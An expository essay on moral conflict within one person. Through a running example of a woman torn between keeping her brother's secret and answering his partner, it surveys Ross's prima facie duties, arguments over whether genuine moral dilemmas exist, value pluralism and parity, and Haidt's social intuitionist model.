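# Moral conflict within one person, and how far human morality is shared in detail

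## Values, conflicts and levels of detail

A person is in moral conflict when her own values favour several acts and she cannot do all of them. Philosophers have discussed such cases since Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. Psychologists took them up much later. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the field in the 1970s, gave boys and young men stories with no obvious right answer and asked them to explain what they thought.

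Moral conflict within one person bears on how much of morality people share. Nearly everyone agrees that harm, betrayal and dishonesty are bad, but people still disagree about what to do when the only way to avoid one is to commit another. Some writers nevertheless hold that a single moral computation, common to all humans, underlies these judgments. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what people are supposed to share, and in how much detail.

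### Ana's promise

Ana's brother is ill. He has told only her, and she has promised to keep his secret. His partner has noticed that something is wrong and asks Ana directly whether she knows what it is. Ana can tell the truth. She can keep the secret, which will probably take an evasion or a small lie. Or she can put the partner off for now and urge her brother to explain it himself.

Honesty is a reason to tell the partner, while loyalty to her brother is a reason to stay silent. Care is a reason for both, because the partner is frightened and may have plans to make, while the brother wanted secrecy because he dreads becoming a patient in his own home. The third course keeps the promise to the letter and may get the partner the truth from the right person, but it also requires her to answer evasively tonight and put some pressure on a sick man.

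A *value*, such as honesty, loyalty or care, is something a person treats as counting for or against an act. The *weight* of a value is how much it counts relative to another when she cannot fully meet both. Her *verdict* is her judgment on the particular case, for example that it would be wrong to tell. A *compromise judgment* is a verdict that partly satisfies two values and fully satisfies neither, as the third course might.

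The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses Plato's example of a borrowed weapon to illustrate a conflict that is easy to resolve. Protecting people from serious harm overrides repaying a debt, and the weapon can be returned once the friend has recovered. Ana's position is closer to another case in the entry, in which a defence lawyer owes her client confidentiality and the court candour, and her client has just lied under oath. Philosophers often reserve the term "moral dilemma" for a conflict in which a person ought to do each of two acts and cannot do both. They disagree about whether such dilemmas exist, but Ana is in conflict whether or not they do.

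### Conflict, weakness, uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose Ana has thought the matter through and concluded that she should ring her brother tonight and press him to speak. She has the evening free, but she watches television instead because she dreads the row. This failure to do what she has judged best is weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's definition, which requires that a person acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Richard Holton instead defines it as a failure to act on one's intentions, a view that *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) discusses. On either definition, Ana is no longer in a moral conflict, because she has already settled what she should do.

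R. M. Hare denied that weakness of will exists. He held that sincerely judging that one ought to do something includes telling oneself to do it, and that anyone who sincerely accepts that command obeys it if able. On this view, if Ana does not ring, either she was psychologically unable to, or she never really thought she should and was only repeating what other people would say. J. L. Austin's example of a diner counts against the first explanation. A dessert is served in exactly as many segments as there are guests, and the diner takes two, perhaps against his principles, but calmly and without losing control. The dispute matters for the study of moral judgment because, if Hare were right, one could infer people's verdicts directly from their choices. Austin's diner seems true to life, and if he is, what Ana does is only evidence of her verdict, and sometimes poor evidence.

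Ana may also hesitate because she does not know whether the illness is infectious, or whether her brother means to tell his partner on Sunday anyway. One conversation with him might settle both points. Factual uncertainty like this has a moral side. *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (Theisen, 2024) gives the example of a truck driver who would be wrong to move off without knowing whether there are people in front of the truck, even if the road is clear. But Ana could learn every relevant fact about the illness and her brother's plans and still be torn, and whatever conflict remained then would be the moral conflict.

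A person can also doubt morality itself. The EA Forum's topic page defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about how to act when one is not certain of any one moral theory. Ana, for instance, might wonder whether promises bind at all apart from the good that keeping them does. But a person can be in conflict without any such doubt. The forum post *Value uncertainty* gives the example of Dana, who values both maximising welfare and respecting people's rights absolutely. Dana may try to work out which of the two values she "really" holds, even though she holds both.

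Usage here is untidy. Another post, *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, files the choice between loyalty to a friend and the common good under uncertainty, and that choice is not far from Ana's. A worked example of Theisen's makes the difference easier to see. A doctor is 70% sure that a twelve-week fetus has no moral status that would make an abortion wrong, and 30% sure that it has. Theisen scores performing the abortion at −100 if the fetus has that status and refusing it at −40 if the fetus does not, with 0 for the other two outcomes. The expected moral value of each option is then its score under each view, multiplied by the doctor's confidence in that view and added up:

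- performing: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−100) = −30
- refusing: 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 0 = −28

Refusing comes out slightly ahead, although the doctor thinks the abortion is probably permissible. If the −40 were −50, the result would be reversed. Theisen acknowledges that the scores are arbitrary, but the calculation separates how sure the doctor is of a moral claim from how much is at stake if the claim is true. Weight is a matter of how much is at stake, so Ana can be certain that loyalty and honesty both count and still be torn between them.

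In real people, how important a consideration seems is hard to separate from how certain they are about it. Ana may well be unsure how much a promise weighs against a frightened person's question, and Theisen counts that as uncertainty about norms too. He objects that the methods used in recent experiments on moral conflict estimate how far a consideration moved people's answers without separating how important they thought it was from how certain they were. Compromises are ambiguous in the same way. If Ana urges her brother to speak, she may think this is the best option, or she may be hedging because she cannot tell which of the two simpler options is right.

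Finally, two people can disagree. Ana's friend Tomas hears the story and thinks she should simply tell the partner. He isn't torn, and by now perhaps Ana isn't either, but their views differ. Duties can also clash between two people who agree. In what philosophers call interpersonal conflicts, two people ought to do different things, and each could do their part, but they cannot both succeed. Two flatmates who have each promised the one spare room to a different friend have this kind of conflict, though they may agree on every moral question.

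### Four senses of "shared"

Saying that Ana and Tomas share a morality could mean that they have the same values, that they give those values the same weights, that they reach the same verdicts, or that they have the same mental machinery, meaning the psychological processes that turn a description of a case into a judgment. The first three differ in level of detail, or grain. Agreement about values is coarse, agreement about weights is finer, and agreement about verdicts is the finest.

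People can agree in the coarser ways without agreeing in the finer ones, as in the following example with invented numbers. The example leaves out the third course and assumes that a person simply adds up the weights on each side.

| | Loyalty | Honesty | Care | Care counts for | Silence | Telling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 4 | silence | 9 | 3 | stay silent |
| Tomas, other weights | 2 | 7 | 4 | silence | 6 | 7 | tell |
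| Tomas, other beliefs | 5 | 3 | 4 | telling | 5 | 7 | tell |

In the second row Tomas has every value that Ana has and accepts her account of the facts. He puts honesty higher and promises lower, and that is enough to reverse the verdict. In the third row his weights are exactly hers. But he believes that the illness is infectious and the partner is at risk, whereas Ana believes that the news would only cause pain a week early, so care moves to the other side of the scale. Same list, same weights, opposite verdicts. (Whether anybody carries fixed weights of this kind in their head is a separate matter, and the sums do not depend on it being true of actual people.)

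People who agree on a verdict can also differ in how they reach it. Suppose Ana and Tomas now both think Ana should urge her brother to speak. Ana's answer came to her at once, and she could not tell you how. It was an intuition, a judgment that appears in the mind without awareness of the steps behind it. Tomas has no feel for these situations. He reached his answer by deliberation, or slow, conscious reasoning, from his grandmother's rule that a secret belongs to the person it is about. We also can't infer much from their agreement on this one case about how much weight each gives to different values, since somebody who cares mainly about honesty and somebody who cares mainly about promises can both settle for the third course.

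Even if the machinery is the same in everyone, that doesn't guarantee any of the other three. Some theorists model moral judgment on Noam Chomsky's account of language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the capacity for moral judgment is innate, along with some basic limits on what a morality can contain, and that culture selects distinct local moralities within those limits. Just as children with the same inborn capacity for language grow up speaking Portuguese or Finnish, Ana and Tomas could have identical machinery and differ even in their lists, if Tomas comes from a place where a promise of secrecy between siblings counts for nothing. Gawronski and Ng (2024) take a similar position about their own field in *Beyond Trolleyology*. They believe that universal principles govern the human mind and can produce systematic differences in behaviour between individuals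 and cultures.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has a theory, still controversial, that all documented moral beliefs fall under a handful of headings, such as harm, justice, authority and purity, and that cultures differ in which of these they emphasise. The theory is therefore not evidence that people everywhere would tell Ana the same thing.

### The switch, the footbridge and two labels

Most experiments on moral conflict use cases very different from Ana's. In two of them, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the *switch* case, pulling a lever would send the trolley onto another track, where it would kill one person. In the *footbridge* case, pushing a man off a bridge would stop the trolley but kill him. Cases like these, in which harming one person would save several, are called sacrificial dilemmas.

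Psychologists label the answers with two terms from moral philosophy. They call approval of pulling the lever or pushing the man "utilitarian", because the act leaves more people alive, and disapproval "deontological", because it conforms to a norm, here the norm against killing. Both terms also refer to whole theories, which a participant can give either answer without accepting. Under utilitarianism, everyone should maximise the welfare of all, with no special priority for themselves or their families, and some versions would require people to give most of their income to strangers. Under deontological theories, some duties and prohibitions hold even when breaking them would do more good.

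Gawronski and Ng identify two flaws in the standard method that make the labels ambiguous. The first is that approving of the sacrifice and rejecting the norm are recorded as the same answer. People high in psychopathy, for example, give more "utilitarian" answers than other people, probably because they mind less about killing the one rather than because they care more about the five. The second flaw is that the "utilitarian" answer usually requires acting and the "deontological" answer requires doing nothing. Gawronski and Ng show why this matters by reversing the footbridge case. A man is about to fall in front of the trolley, which would kill him and save the five, and a bystander could catch his arm. Someone devoted to the norm and someone who merely dislikes interfering would both refuse to push the man in the ordinary case, so a researcher would label both deontological. In the reversed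 case, the first would catch his arm and the second would let him fall.

In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2015) argues that egoists also reject conventional moral rules, and that impartiality is what distinguishes utilitarians. Participants' answers to trolley dilemmas are not very impartial. They shift considerably depending on whether the people on the tracks are compatriots or foreigners, family or strangers, and ordinary participants approve of the sacrifice more readily when they stand to gain from it themselves. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane and his collaborators compared people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with their willingness to give money to the poor in distant countries, their refusal to favour compatriots and their identification with humanity as a whole. A later paper from the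 same group, *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, summarises the relation as either absent or negative.

That finding is strong evidence against inferring a person's moral theory from their answer, but weaker evidence that nobody approves of the sacrifice out of concern for the five. If some participants approve because they care about the greater number and others because killing bothers them less, the two groups could cancel out in a correlation. This is another example of the first flaw Gawronski and Ng describe.

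Factual uncertainty also affects participants' answers. The experimenter stipulates that the five will live if the one dies, but participants may not believe it. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* reports that most participants did not treat the stated outcomes as certain, and that they were less willing to sacrifice the one when the text said an outcome "will" follow than when it gave the probability as 100%. So a participant who refuses to push the man may have a firm rule against killing, or may doubt that his body would stop the trolley.

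## Whether one person's duties can truly conflict

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory does not allow genuine moral dilemmas. Philosophers have seriously challenged that assumption only in the past sixty years or so. If the older view is right, Ana has one duty tonight and her difficulty is working out what it is, but if the challengers are right, she may do wrong whatever she does.

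### Ross's prima facie duties

Ross's version of the older view still leaves considerable room for conflict. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. Nearly everyone thinks she should break the promise. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, explains that the promise and the other people's distress both bear on what she should do, but relieving the distress is, in the circumstances, "more of a duty". He calls such considerations *prima facie duties*. Keeping a promise is a prima facie duty because it would be her actual duty if the act had no other morally significant features. Ross apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He meant an objective fact about the situation, and the promise still counts even when she is right to break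 it.

Ross's list contains keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring anyone. He then counted merit and self-improvement as part of doing good, which leaves the five basic duties given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). A person's actual duty, which he called her *duty proper*, is whichever available act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

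No fixed ranking of the duties on Ross's list determines how they balance. Ross thought that not harming people generally outweighs benefiting them, and that keeping promises normally comes before general good works, but that a large enough benefit can reverse either priority. He was as sure of these general duties as of the axioms of arithmetic, but he thought people can have only probable opinions, never certainty, about whether a particular act is right. He compared that judgment to deciding how beautiful a poem is as a whole, which nobody deduces from its good and bad lines.

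John Rawls complained that a list of principles with no reasonable criteria for weighing them is "half a conception". The encyclopedia's entry on Ross replies that Rawls gets his ordering by putting basic rights absolutely above fair distribution, and that it is hard to believe a massive gain for the worst off could never justify a trivial violation of a right. That seems a fair objection to fixed rankings, though it doesn't help Ana much.

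Ross also had to show that there is more than one consideration to weigh. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Suppose that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thought it plain that so small a gain does not justify breaking the promise. Moore's side can reply that keeping the promise also adds *x* units by strengthening general trust, while breaking it loses *y* units by damaging that trust. The totals are then 1,000 + *x* for keeping it and 1,001 − *y* for breaking it. Ross then raises the immediate good of breaking it to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. Even after *y* is subtracted, breaking the promise produces *z* more units than keeping it, and Moore must say that one should break it however small *z* is.

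The example is persuasive, but other cases favour Moore. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge imagined a man who has promised to replace a friend's violin string by tomorrow afternoon, but the friend then falls ill and can never play again. Nobody thinks the man still has to replace the string. Moore can say that replacing it would do no good, whereas Ross has to read an unspoken condition into the promise.

Ross derived the duty not to lie partly from the duty not to injure people and partly from an implicit promise, made by anyone who enters a conversation, to say what they really think. On this view, if Ana lies to the partner, she breaks an implicit promise in order to keep an explicit one. Her conflict between loyalty and honesty is therefore partly a conflict within the duty to keep promises.

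### The argument that strict dilemmas are impossible

Ross holds that considerations conflict but actual duties never do. A short argument is supposed to show that actual duties could never conflict. In Ana's case, it goes as follows.

1. Ana ought to tell the partner the truth tonight.
2. Ana ought to keep her brother's secret tonight.
3. She cannot do both.
4. If a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both. (Philosophers call this principle *agglomeration*.)
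5. So Ana ought to do both. (From 1, 2 and 4.)
6. If a person ought to do something, she can do it. ("Ought" implies "can".)
7. So Ana can do both. (From 5 and 6.)

Line 7 contradicts line 3, and line 3 is a plain fact about Ana's evening. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist, such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, conclude that lines 1 and 2 are never both true. Ross can agree, because on his view only one of the two acts is Ana's duty proper.

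E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, who defended dilemmas, gave up line 6. A case of Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's makes this tempting. A man who has promised to meet a friend at six goes to a distant cinema instead, and by half past five he can no longer get back in time. If "ought" implies "can", he has escaped his obligation by making himself unable to meet it. (One could answer that his fault was going to the cinema, and that he committed it while he could still have done otherwise.)

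Rejecting line 6 leaves line 5 in place, which causes another problem. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Moral Dilemmas*, Shyam Nair adds the principle that if something ought to be the case, then whatever follows from it ought to be the case too. Everything follows from a contradiction, so if Ana ought to do two things that are impossible together, she ought to do anything at all, including setting fire to the house.

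Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected line 4 instead. Williams argued that nobody who understands that he is in a conflict thinks he ought to do both things: "What he thinks is that he ought to do each of them" (quoted in Beirlaen 2011, *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*). Similarly, he can do each of them but not both.

Beirlaen accepts this about conflicts but objects that ordinary reasoning needs agglomeration elsewhere. Suppose that Smith is legally required to fight in the army or do alternative service, and that as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Everyone would conclude that he ought to do alternative service, but reaching that conclusion requires combining the two obligations into one (fight or serve, and don't fight). Beirlaen proposes combining obligations only when the person can meet both, which lets Smith's obligations combine but not Ana's. This fits how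 people reason, but defenders of dilemmas need a reason for the restriction other than that it saves dilemmas. Otherwise, each side will simply be insisting on its own starting point.

Another argument does not use agglomeration. If Ana ought to do something, she ought to do whatever doing it necessarily involves. Keeping the secret tonight necessarily involves not telling. So if she ought to keep the secret, she ought not to tell, and by line 1 she also ought to tell. The same act would then be both obligatory and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* rates the principles behind this argument as harder to deny than agglomeration. Defenders of real conflicts of duty usually attack the principle that we ought to do whatever our duties necessarily involve, which has strange consequences. A passer-by ought to bandage an injured traveller, and bandaging him necessarily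 involves there being an injured traveller, but nobody ought to make sure there is one.

Anyone who believes in strict dilemmas must reject some of the principles behind the two arguments, and rejecting agglomeration alone is not enough. Whether that is justified depends on how good the evidence for dilemmas is. Hard cases by themselves are weak evidence, since one duty may be more important even when the person can't tell which. Philosophers have therefore looked at how people feel after they choose.

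### Regret and guilt after the choice

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but he lived with his mother and was her only consolation. Whether he left or stayed, he would probably feel guilty, either about her or about the cause. This guilt, called *moral residue*, is the basis of the best-known argument that moral dilemmas exist.

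Bernard Williams (1965) argued in *Ethical Consistency* that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who finds that two of her beliefs cannot both be true, and decides which one is, stops believing the other. But when two desires conflict, the one she does not act on may survive as regret for what she missed. Similarly, Sartre's student can decide that he ought to fight and still feel the pull of his duty to his mother.

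Later writers turned this into an explicit argument. Guilt is appropriate for the student whichever way he chooses, and guilt is appropriate only when a person has done wrong, so he does wrong either way.

Opponents reply that some painful feeling is certainly appropriate, but that it may be regret, which does not require wrongdoing. Edmund Santurri gives the example of an army medic who can save a soldier's life only by amputating his leg with too little anaesthetic. She will regret the pain intensely and is right not to think she did wrong. The strength of the feeling does not distinguish guilt from regret, since either can be mild or severe. Insisting that the student should feel guilt assumes that he did wrong, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Nair notes that this reply works only if guilt and regret can't be told apart except by the belief that one did wrong. If there is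 another way, the argument from guilt might still work, though its defenders would have to say what it is.

Even guilt may be appropriate when someone has done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a seven-year-old when the boy's sledge slides under his car. Bill is not at fault, but we would find it strange if he said he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. Owing amends is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a small promise to a friend in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the friend.

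Ross's theory explains such feelings fairly well, because a prima facie duty continues to exist after something weightier has defeated it. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should feel regret for not acting on a defeated reason, and Ross arguably needs that step too. Still, residue is decent evidence that the value a person acted against still matters to her. If Ana keeps the secret and feels bad about the partner all week, her feelings don't show that she has changed her mind or that she never cared about honesty.

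Part of the dispute is about what "wrong" means. Sayre-McCord's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) counts a dilemma as genuine only if blame or guilt would be appropriate whichever option the person took. It adds that the less it means to call an act wrong, the less it matters whether dilemmas exist. Conklin's *A Unified Framework for Moral Appraisal* (2020) uses "wrong" in a weaker sense, in which an act can be both wrong and permissible. In Aeschylus, Orestes must either kill his mother or leave his father unavenged. Conklin holds that both courses are wrong, but that Orestes can be justified in taking the one that the god Apollo reveals to be preferable. On this view, Ana might wrong the partner by staying silent and still be justified.

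### Rules that clash without being inconsistent

Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), argued that a person can be torn between her values without those values being incoherent. She illustrated this with a card game in which two players divide a shuffled deck and turn up their top cards together. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low cards. When one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, each has won by one rule and lost by the other. But the cards could fall so that this never happens, for instance if the black card is the higher one whenever the colours differ. The players could then obey both rules throughout the game.

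*Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell 1988) quotes Marcus's definition: "rules are consistent if there are possible circumstances in which no conflict will emerge". Ana's principles are consistent by this definition, because in a world where the partner never asks, she can keep her word and tell no lies. Williams gives an example of principles that would be inconsistent: a man thinks he ought to take no part in any blood sport and also that he ought to go foxhunting. No circumstances would let him do both.

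McConnell accepts the definition but doubts that it removes what bothers people about dilemmas. The defence lawyer with the lying client takes no comfort in knowing that her duties would not clash in a world without perjury. She wants to know what to do, and she cannot learn that from a theory that requires two incompatible acts. Marcus drew the practical lesson that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often. Ana, for example, could stop promising secrecy before she has heard the secret. But consistency in Marcus's sense is easy to achieve, because principles that clashed every day in the actual world would still be consistent if they could all be obeyed in some other world.

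Ranking the principles would settle some conflicts, for instance if Marcus's players agreed that colour comes before height. But it can't settle a conflict that comes from a single principle. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which one of her two children will live, and that both will die if she refuses. She has the same reason to save each child, and it makes no sense to say that a principle overrides itself.

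Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist answer that Sophie has a disjunctive duty, to save one child *or* the other. Most people think this way about a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers, and believe she does no wrong whichever one she saves. This answer is harder to accept in Sophie's case, because she has to give up a child to be killed. Some philosophers accept it when both options are duties but not when both are forbidden. Either way, someone who knew all of Sophie's values and exactly how much weight she gives them could not predict from these which child she will choose. Two people with the same values, weights and beliefs could choose differently in her place without disagreeing about anything.

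### Values with no common scale

Most conflicts are not symmetrical. According to *value pluralism*, there are several basic values, none of which is merely a means to another or a form of it. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known modern defender, argued that the ends people rightly pursue sometimes conflict, and that no formula will reconcile them all without loss. Thomas Nagel, in *The Fragmentation of Value* (1979), traced conflicts to five kinds of value: obligations to particular people or institutions, general rights, the welfare of everyone affected, the intrinsic worth of things like scientific discovery or art, and commitment to one's own projects. He doubted that a single scale could cover considerations so different in origin. But he thought decisions were still possible, because people can judge well even when no one can state a rule for doing so.

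Michael Stocker, in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), connected pluralism with regret. He argued that if there were only one value, a person who took the better option would have nothing to regret, since she would have got more of the only thing that mattered. With several values, the better option may lack something that the worse one had. Sophie's case makes this explanation look incomplete, because she regrets the loss of a particular child, and her regret doesn't depend on there being a second basic value. Stocker also denied that plural values rule out comparison, and he seems right. People often compare unlike things, as when they judge that a friend's life matters more than a lunch appointment.

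Values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them both. Options are *incomparable* if, in addition, there is no truth about how they rank. The *small-improvement argument* is the usual way to argue that the options in a hard choice are not simply tied. Suppose that Ana has thought hard about telling the partner and staying silent, and judges neither to be better. Now suppose the first option is slightly improved, because she could tell the partner on an evening when the partner's sister is staying and can keep the partner company afterwards.

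1. Telling is not better than silence, and silence is not better than telling.
2. Telling with the sister there is better than telling without her.
3. Telling with the sister there is still not better than silence.
4. If telling and silence were equally good, anything better than telling would be better than silence.
5. So telling and silence are not equally good.

When two options are equally good, like two piles of ten identical coins, adding one coin to either pile makes it the better choice. A similarly small improvement to telling or silence would not settle Ana's choice. If this argument works, telling is neither better nor worse than silence, nor equally good.

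One response is that the two duties are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that they can instead be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She asks how Mozart and Michelangelo compare in creativity. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly improved Mozart would not clearly beat Michelangelo, so they are not equals either. She then imagines a very bad artist, Talentlessi, whom Mozart plainly surpasses, and who improves by tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no single tiny step could turn an artist who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not. So Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although none of the three usual relations holds between them.

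Critics distrust this reasoning because it resembles the old puzzle in which taking away one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. John Broome, for one, thinks that in such cases it is vague which option is better. A simpler objection is that one option may be slightly better, but one visiting sister makes too little difference for Ana to tell which. Ross could easily accept this, since he thought that nobody is ever certain of a particular duty. I do not see how Ana could rule it out by examining her own hesitation, since ignorance and parity would feel much the same.

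A single number may not be able to represent the weight of a value. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, which leaves no room for parity. Ranges allow it. Leaving care aside, suppose that loyalty and honesty may each reasonably count for anything from 4 to 6 in Ana's case. Some permitted weights favour silence and others favour telling. Adding 1 to telling, for the sister's company, improves that option whatever weight honesty has. But it does not settle the choice, because if honesty counts for 4 and loyalty for 6, telling totals only 5 and silence is still favoured. If people's values are like this, two people can share every range and reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken.

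### Being of two minds

Ana might be unable to settle on one side, however long she thinks. Harry Frankfurt, in essays such as *The Faintest Passion* (1992), treats this kind of ambivalence as a defect of the will. He accepts that a healthy person can have conflicting desires. A man may want to shout at his colleague and be wholly against doing it. His will is undivided, and the urge is something he has to manage. The ambivalent person is divided about what she herself stands for. Whatever she does, she acts against something she has not disowned, so she cannot be fully satisfied with it. Frankfurt's ideal is *wholeheartedness*, which requires her to be fully committed to one side, though the other may still trouble her.

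Patricia Marino disagrees in *Ambivalence, Valuational Inconsistency, and the Divided Self* (2011). She uses a test much like Marcus's, on which a person's values are inconsistent only if no possible world contains everything that person values. Most conflicts, including Ana's, do not involve inconsistent values by that test. Marino also argues that even inconsistent values need not be irrational or self-defeating. Someone who values two things that could never exist together is in much the same practical position as someone whose values clash through bad luck. Both have to give up some of what they care about and can decide when and how much.

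Frankfurt's view is most convincing about conduct. If Ana told the partner on Monday and on Tuesday swore that she had made it up, she would betray both people and help neither. But she can avoid that without resolving her inner conflict. She can keep quiet this week, press her brother to speak by Sunday, and still think that the partner had a real claim to an answer. Frankfurt could accept all of this as long as she fully endorsed her silence. Marino's view is less demanding, since it lets Ana keep the secret and remain ambivalent about doing so.

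## Judging by intuition: the social intuitionist model

Ross imagined a person who looks at the considerations on each side and forms an opinion about which is weightier. Kohlberg gave conscious thought an even larger role. He held that feelings could enter into a moral decision, but that people made the decision by reasoning. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that people usually have an intuition first that an act is right or wrong, and reason afterwards, mostly to persuade somebody else. He called this the *social intuitionist model*. It describes how people judge, not how they ought to, and Haidt accepted that following intuitions can have disastrous results in matters such as public health. He presented the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment.

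### From the first feeling to the argument

Haidt defined a moral intuition as including both a judgment and a feeling of liking or disliking. Reasoning takes effort, and the person is aware of at least some of the steps. Haidt counted both as forms of thinking, so his contrast is between two kinds of thinking rather than between emotion and thought. His model connects intuition and reasoning through six processes, which he called links, of which four are common and two are rare.

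Suppose the partner asks Ana whether she knows what is wrong, and telling feels like a betrayal before she has thought about it. This is the *intuitive judgment* link. Haidt's main evidence for it is that people evaluate things quickly. Flashing a pleasant or unpleasant word on a screen changes how long people take to evaluate whatever they see next, which suggests that feelings arise within a quarter of a second. People who watch a stranger for five seconds also form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer.

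Ana then finds reasons. It is her brother's illness, she thinks, and he will talk about it when he is ready. Haidt thought that such reasons usually come too late to have caused the judgment, and that people look for them the way a lawyer looks for points in a client's favour. He called this *post-hoc reasoning*. In a 1966 experiment he cites, participants who took a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and other symptoms of electric shock tolerated four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only a quarter of them said so when asked. The rest made up other explanations, and one supposed that building radios as a teenager had got him used to shocks. The experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they did something, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong about why they condemn something.

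When Ana gives Tomas her reasons, she is attempting *reasoned persuasion*. Haidt thought this rarely succeeds, and that when it does, the argument has usually prompted a new intuition in the listener rather than compelled agreement by logic. *Social persuasion* needs no argument. If Ana likes Tomas, she will feel some pull towards his view when he merely says "just tell". Haidt cites a study in which people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose opinion they knew. They shifted their stated opinions towards the partner's before the discussion began.

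*Reasoned judgment*, one of the two rare links, occurs when a person argues herself out of her first intuition by logic alone. Haidt expected this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has plenty of spare mental capacity. A strong intuition persists alongside the new judgment, which psychologists call a dual attitude. Ana might convince herself that she should tell the partner, say so to Tomas, and still feel like a traitor. To an observer, this would look exactly like moral residue, but the feeling would remain because her reasoning had failed to change it, not necessarily because she still thought the promise counted.

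### When a second intuition competes with the first

Haidt explains conflict within one person through the other rare link, *private reflection*. While thinking about a situation, a person may call up a new intuition that contradicts the first, usually by imagining themselves in somebody else's position. Ana pictures herself as the partner, lying awake beside a man who won't say what is wrong with him, and now silence feels cruel. Her two intuitions compete, and Haidt allowed two ways for the competition to end. Either she goes with the stronger intuition, or she consciously applies a rule to choose between them, perhaps the rule of Tomas's grandmother that a secret belongs to the person it is about.

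If the stronger intuition wins, Ana's verdict depends on whose position she imagines and how vividly, and the weight of a value is just the strength of a feeling at that moment. If a rule decides, conscious reasoning produces the verdict, as Kohlberg held. Haidt doesn't explain when each of these happens. The claim that the stronger intuition wins also needs a measure of strength that is independent of the verdict. Without one, we would infer from Ana's silence that loyalty was stronger, and then use its strength to explain her silence.

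Compromise is also hard to explain as one intuition prevailing over another. Ana may decide to put the partner off and press her brother to speak, which neither intuition prompts her to do. This idea may come to her as a third intuition. Or she may work it out by looking for an act that partly satisfies both values, in which case her reasoning has done more than defend a verdict or choose between two.

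Private reflection may also be much more common in conflicts than in moral judgment generally. Haidt says that people reason mainly when their intuitions conflict or when the social situation requires them to examine the case thoroughly. In his example, a friend complains that a man called Robert has mistreated her. You will probably just agree, but if Robert is your friend too, agreeing becomes uncomfortable and you start to think carefully about what happened. Ana cares about both her brother and his partner, so even by Haidt's account she is unusually likely to reason. How often people are in her position may depend partly on upbringing. Haidt suggests that a culture which cultivated every possible human moral intuition would risk paralysing its members, and that cultures avoid this by emphasising some and letting others weaken.

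### Julie and Mark

Haidt's most famous evidence comes from a story about a brother and sister, both college students, who decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that it was wrong and then have trouble explaining why.

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) put this story to undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Later papers differ on whether there were 30 or 31 participants. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students also heard a story about cannibalism and Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who could save his dying wife by stealing a drug. The experimenter then asked them to drink juice into which a sterilised cockroach had been dipped, and to agree in writing to hand over their souls after death. The researchers expected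 the students to weigh the arguments about Heinz, but to react to the other four tasks with a firm "no" that they could not explain.

An interviewer argued against whatever the students said about Julie and Mark, mainly by pointing out that no harm was done and that a disgusting act is not necessarily wrong. The share of students who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong rose from 20% to 32% during the interview. Many of the others abandoned one argument after another without changing their verdict. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, which they defined as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". The signs included confusion, dropped arguments, assertions such as "it's just wrong" and admissions of having no reason.

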